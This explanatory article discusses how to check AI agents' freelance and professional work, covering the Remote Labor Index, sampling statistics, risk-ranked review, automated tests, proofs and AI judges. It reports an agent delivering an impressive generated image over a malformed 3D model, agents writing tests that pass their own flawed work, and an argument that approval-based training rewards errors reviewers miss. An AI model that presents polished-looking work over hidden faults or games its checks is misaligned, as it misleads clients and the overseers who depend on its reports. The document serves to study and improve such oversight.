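The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients paid people to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects cover 23 kinds of freelance work, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent's score, its automation rate, is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

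When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 has since scored 41.3%. An estimate of how reliable agents are at freelance work would have gone out of date within months, whichever domain it came from.

The July results are not broken down by type of project, but they are broken down by how long the work had taken a professional. Agents did no worse on longer projects, and if anything slightly better. They could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. Within coding, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for agents, but this relationship does not hold across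 different kinds of work. This is one reason that matching tasks on hours only partly controls for difficulty.

In one of the projects, the brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator to make it. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was malformed and had no surface textures. An architect would have rejected the work after opening the 3D file, but a client without the right skills could have looked only at the picture and been impressed.

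A high place in general rankings does not show that a model's work is good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities.

### Sending a random sample to a specialist

An error rate from another domain is therefore only a starting guess, and even a few days of a lawyer's time can improve on it. Suppose the lawyer checks 60 contracts, picked at random from the agent's work, and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of all the contracts were faulty, the chance of picking 60 good ones would be

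> 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

A rate much above 5% is therefore unlikely, but 5% itself is still possible. For a sample with no errors, a good approximation to the upper limit, at the usual 95% confidence, is

> highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tasks checked

For each sample size, the table shows what a sample with no errors would establish, and how often an agent that makes errors in only 1% of tasks would produce such a sample.

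| Tasks checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 150 | 2% | 22% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

Requiring a sample with no errors would reject many good agents. If the lawyer finds one faulty contract in 60, the upper limit on the agent's error rate rises to about 8%, and with three it is about 12%. The accountant should decide in advance what error rate they will accept and how many times they will repeat the test. An agent with a 5% error rate has a 4.6% chance of passing a single test by luck, but a 13% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If the accountant adjusts the prompt after each failure and tries again, a pass on the third attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

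The limit also assumes that the lawyer notices every faulty contract. If the lawyer notices only 80% of them, about the rate radiologists achieved with reports in their own field, the limit for a sample of 60 with no faults found rises from 4.9% to about 6% (4.9% ÷ 0.8).

The best sample comes from contracts that the accountant has already checked and corrected. The result then gives an upper limit on the rate of remaining errors, which is what matters to clients, and the accountant does not need to know what share of errors they catch. This limit applies only to contracts like those in the batch, so a clean sample of office leases gives little information about the agent's first employment contract.

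### Reviewing the riskiest work first

A random sample measures the error rate but removes few errors, because the lawyer spends most of the time reading contracts with nothing wrong in them. If there is some way to tell which contracts are most likely to be faulty, the lawyer can read those first. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a formula for the error rate in the work that nobody reviews:

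> error rate in unreviewed work = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors selected) ÷ (1 − share of work reviewed)

Suppose 20 of 100 contracts are faulty, and the 25 that look riskiest include 60% of the faulty ones. Then

> 20% × (1 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 10.7%

In other words, 12 of the faulty contracts go to the reviewer, and the other 8 are among the 75 that nobody reads.

A reviewer can select a faulty contract and still miss the fault. The accountant, who recognises only 30% of the errors in contracts, will find on average 3.6 of the 12 errors in the contracts they read and miss 8.4. With the 8 errors in the unread contracts, 16.4 errors remain per 100 contracts. The table compares this with other ways of reviewing the same 100 contracts, assuming that the lawyer recognises 80% of errors and that each faulty contract contains one error.

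| Reviewer | What they read | Errors left per 100 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 25 at random | 18.5 |
| Accountant | The riskiest 25 | 16.4 |
| Accountant | All 100 | 14.0 |
| Lawyer | 25 at random | 16.0 |
| Lawyer | The riskiest 25 | 10.4 |

The lawyer leaves fewer errors after reading the riskiest quarter of the contracts than the accountant does after reading all of them. Choosing the riskiest contracts helps the accountant much less, because they can't recognise most of the errors in them. Those errors may also be harder to spot than the ones in other contracts, in which case both reviewers would do worse than the table shows.

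A reviewer who can read only some of an agent's answers needs a good ranking of which are most likely to be wrong. Gulati and Wunder compared two such rankings for answers to mathematics questions by small open models. One asked the model whether its answer was right and used the probability it assigned to replying "yes" rather than "no". The other used a probe, a simple program trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity. When a reviewer could read only 5% of the answers, the probe selected more of the errors in all six comparisons, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. In one comparison, the rankings did not clearly differ in AUC, which averages performance over every possible amount of review, yet the probe selected 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Someone choosing a ranking should therefore look at how many errors it selects in the number of answers they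 can read.

The probes became less accurate whenever the researchers trained them on one set of questions and used them on another. The two sets also differed in some technical settings, so the change of subject may not be the only cause. Even so, a risk ranking that works for bookkeeping may not work for contracts, so the lawyer should test it on contracts before relying on it.

Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, built a ranking from the specialists' corrections. They used GPT-5-mini to determine from cancer patients' records whether each change of drugs began a new stage of treatment. Its errors were concentrated in a few situations. Changes that involved a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors, while switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of changes but only 5.4% of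 the errors.

The method groups similar decisions and estimates the chance that the model is wrong from how often clinicians have overturned it in that group:

> estimated chance of error = (decisions overturned + 4 × starting guess) ÷ (decisions checked + 4)

For contracts, suppose the starting guess for indemnity clauses is 10% and carries the weight of four reviewed cases. If a lawyer overturns three of the first six decisions on these clauses, the estimate rises to (3 + 0.4) ÷ (6 + 4), or 34%, and other contracts with indemnity clauses move up the list. In Oni and colleagues' method, the starting guess depends on how consistently clinicians decide that type of case. The model also receives the clinicians' decisions as examples for later cases.

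In simulations with the records of 136 patients, clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients to reduce the residual error to 5%. They would have had to review 62.2% if they had chosen patients by the model's stated confidence, 81.9% if they had chosen at random, and 29.8% even if they had known exactly which patients the model got wrong. The study covers one disease and one inexpensive model, and treats the clinicians' decisions as correct.

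Oni and colleagues define residual error as the number of unreviewed patients with a mistake divided by the number of all patients, including the reviewed ones. Their 5% means about 9% of the unreviewed patients had a mistake (5 ÷ 55.4). Gulati and Wunder's formula divides by unreviewed work only, so anyone comparing figures from different sources needs to check which denominator each source uses.

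A lawyer who reads only the riskiest contracts can't estimate the overall error rate and will miss errors in contracts that look safe, so it makes sense to also read a random sample of the rest. A lawyer with time for 60 contracts could read the 40 riskiest and 20 chosen at random from the others. However, finding no errors in those 20 would rule out only error rates above 14% among the contracts that weren't picked for risk.

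### Tests, proofs and sources

Some checks need no specialist, or need one only once. How well these checks work depends on whether the task has a clear standard. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls tasks "crisp" if experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may disagree. Most work mixes the two. Reviewing a contract, for example, includes the crisp task of checking that its payment dates are consistent and the fuzzy task of judging whether its liability clause is fair.

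Automated tests are useful for the parts of a task that have clear right and wrong answers, but a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the code that had passed automated tests, but would rarely have accepted code that had failed. Someone also has to know what to test. If an agent misunderstands the task and writes tests for its own work, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the work will pass.

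A computer-checked proof offers much more certainty. The agent writes the proof in a formal language, and a program verifies that every step follows from the ones before. A reader who trusts the program does not have to understand the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, but this is far less work than checking the proof. The method is of little use for judging a contract, because nobody has a formal definition of a good contract.

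An evaluator from outside the field can do only part of a source check. An accountant can look up whether a court case exists, which would have caught many of the invented citations that lawyers have filed. Deciding whether a real case supports the agent's argument is harder, and noticing that the agent left out a more important case requires knowing the field. An accountant who confirms that every cited case exists still has not checked the legal reasoning.

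A non-specialist can also run a round-trip check like those in DELEGATE-52. The accountant can ask the agent to convert a document, ask it in a separate session to convert the result back, and compare the final version with the original. Counting the entries before and after is simpler but catches only missing content. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but changed it to something wrong. A round trip can't show that the original was right. A model that made no changes would also pass, so the accountant needs to look at the intermediate version too.

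Checking a translation by translating it back into the original language can miss errors. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had AI models translate Buddhist scriptures from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English and then back. The result was only a weak guide to where the errors were, probably because a wrong English word can still lead back to the right Pali one.

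### AI judges

A second AI model can read all of the work that the evaluator cannot judge. The evidence suggests that AI judges are better at ranking work than at measuring how much of it is acceptable.

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the files in professional software and decides whether a client would accept the work. The researchers tuned its threshold on four earlier models so that it accepted about as many projects as human evaluators had, then applied it to two newer models.

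| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5's figures correspond to people accepting 15 of 240 projects and the judge accepting 43, so the judge accepted at least 28 projects that people had rejected. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90). The researchers believe the judge failed because judging the work requires operating the same software that agents struggle with. For example, a judge that can't inspect a 3D model will accept the generated picture of the bathroom. The result also shows that a correction measured on one agent may not hold for another.

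Judges can do worse still when the differences are subtle. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how much a document had changed, and its scores explained at most 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs. But OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts only about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

For choosing what a specialist should read, a judge does not have to be right about every piece of work. Metzger had three models translate 15,493 passages and asked a panel of stronger models to score the translations without seeing a human version. The 10% of translations with the worst scores contained 81.6% of the major errors in a sample of 3,000. Using the formula for unreviewed work,

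> (1 − 0.816) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.20

so a specialist who read that tenth would leave the rest with about a fifth of the original rate of major errors.

Other AI models had labelled those errors with the help of a human translation, so the 81.6% partly measures agreement between AI systems. On 500 translations that Metzger labelled himself, the panel's scores were still the best signal he tested. The panel's advantage depended on its being stronger than the translators, since a panel of models from the translators' own class was still useful but did clearly worse. Someone who already uses the strongest available agent can't get that advantage.

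Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors will get past all three. If they have the same blind spots, 20% could still get through. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to share more blind spots than people do, because AI systems are often built on the same model or trained on similar data.

An AI critic can also improve the work before anyone measures it. The Center for AI Safety had a second agent review each project and send it back until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out, and reports that this improved the results. But the same critic should not estimate how many errors are left, since it has already approved the work.

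### Errors that training leaves behind

A similar problem may arise during training. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that this concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Training discourages only the errors that reviewers notice, and may even reward those they miss.

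The invented numbers below show how this would affect an error count. The reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made before training | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Found before training | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Made after training | 1 | 8 | 9 |
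| Found after training | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The agent makes 55% fewer errors, but the number the reviewer finds falls by 77%. This is because the reviewer now detects only 28% of the errors, down from 55%, despite checking as carefully as before. If the reviewer corrected the new count using the old detection rate, they would estimate between four and five errors when there are nine.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this but did not test it experimentally. They focus mainly on AI agents that do safety research, and they accept that many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch. When developers train a model with automated tests or computer-checked proofs instead of human approval, the remaining errors should be those that the checks miss, which people may or may not notice. The effect is therefore likely to be strongest in fuzzy work, where human approval is often the only signal.

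If the argument is right, evaluators should remeasure their detection rate whenever the agent's model changes, by planting errors that specialists found in the new version's work. A random sample is also safer than a risk ranking, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what an error looks like. However, the specialist who checks the sample may be the kind of reviewer whose approval shaped the model, and so could still miss some errors.

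Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most fields later events expose the mistakes that reviewers miss. If an accountant uses an agent for bookkeeping, its errors tend to surface within weeks, when the bank statement arrives or a supplier complains. If the accountant also uses it for contracts, an unenforceable clause may do no visible harm until a dispute years later, and by then the accountant may have used the agent for hundreds of other contracts.
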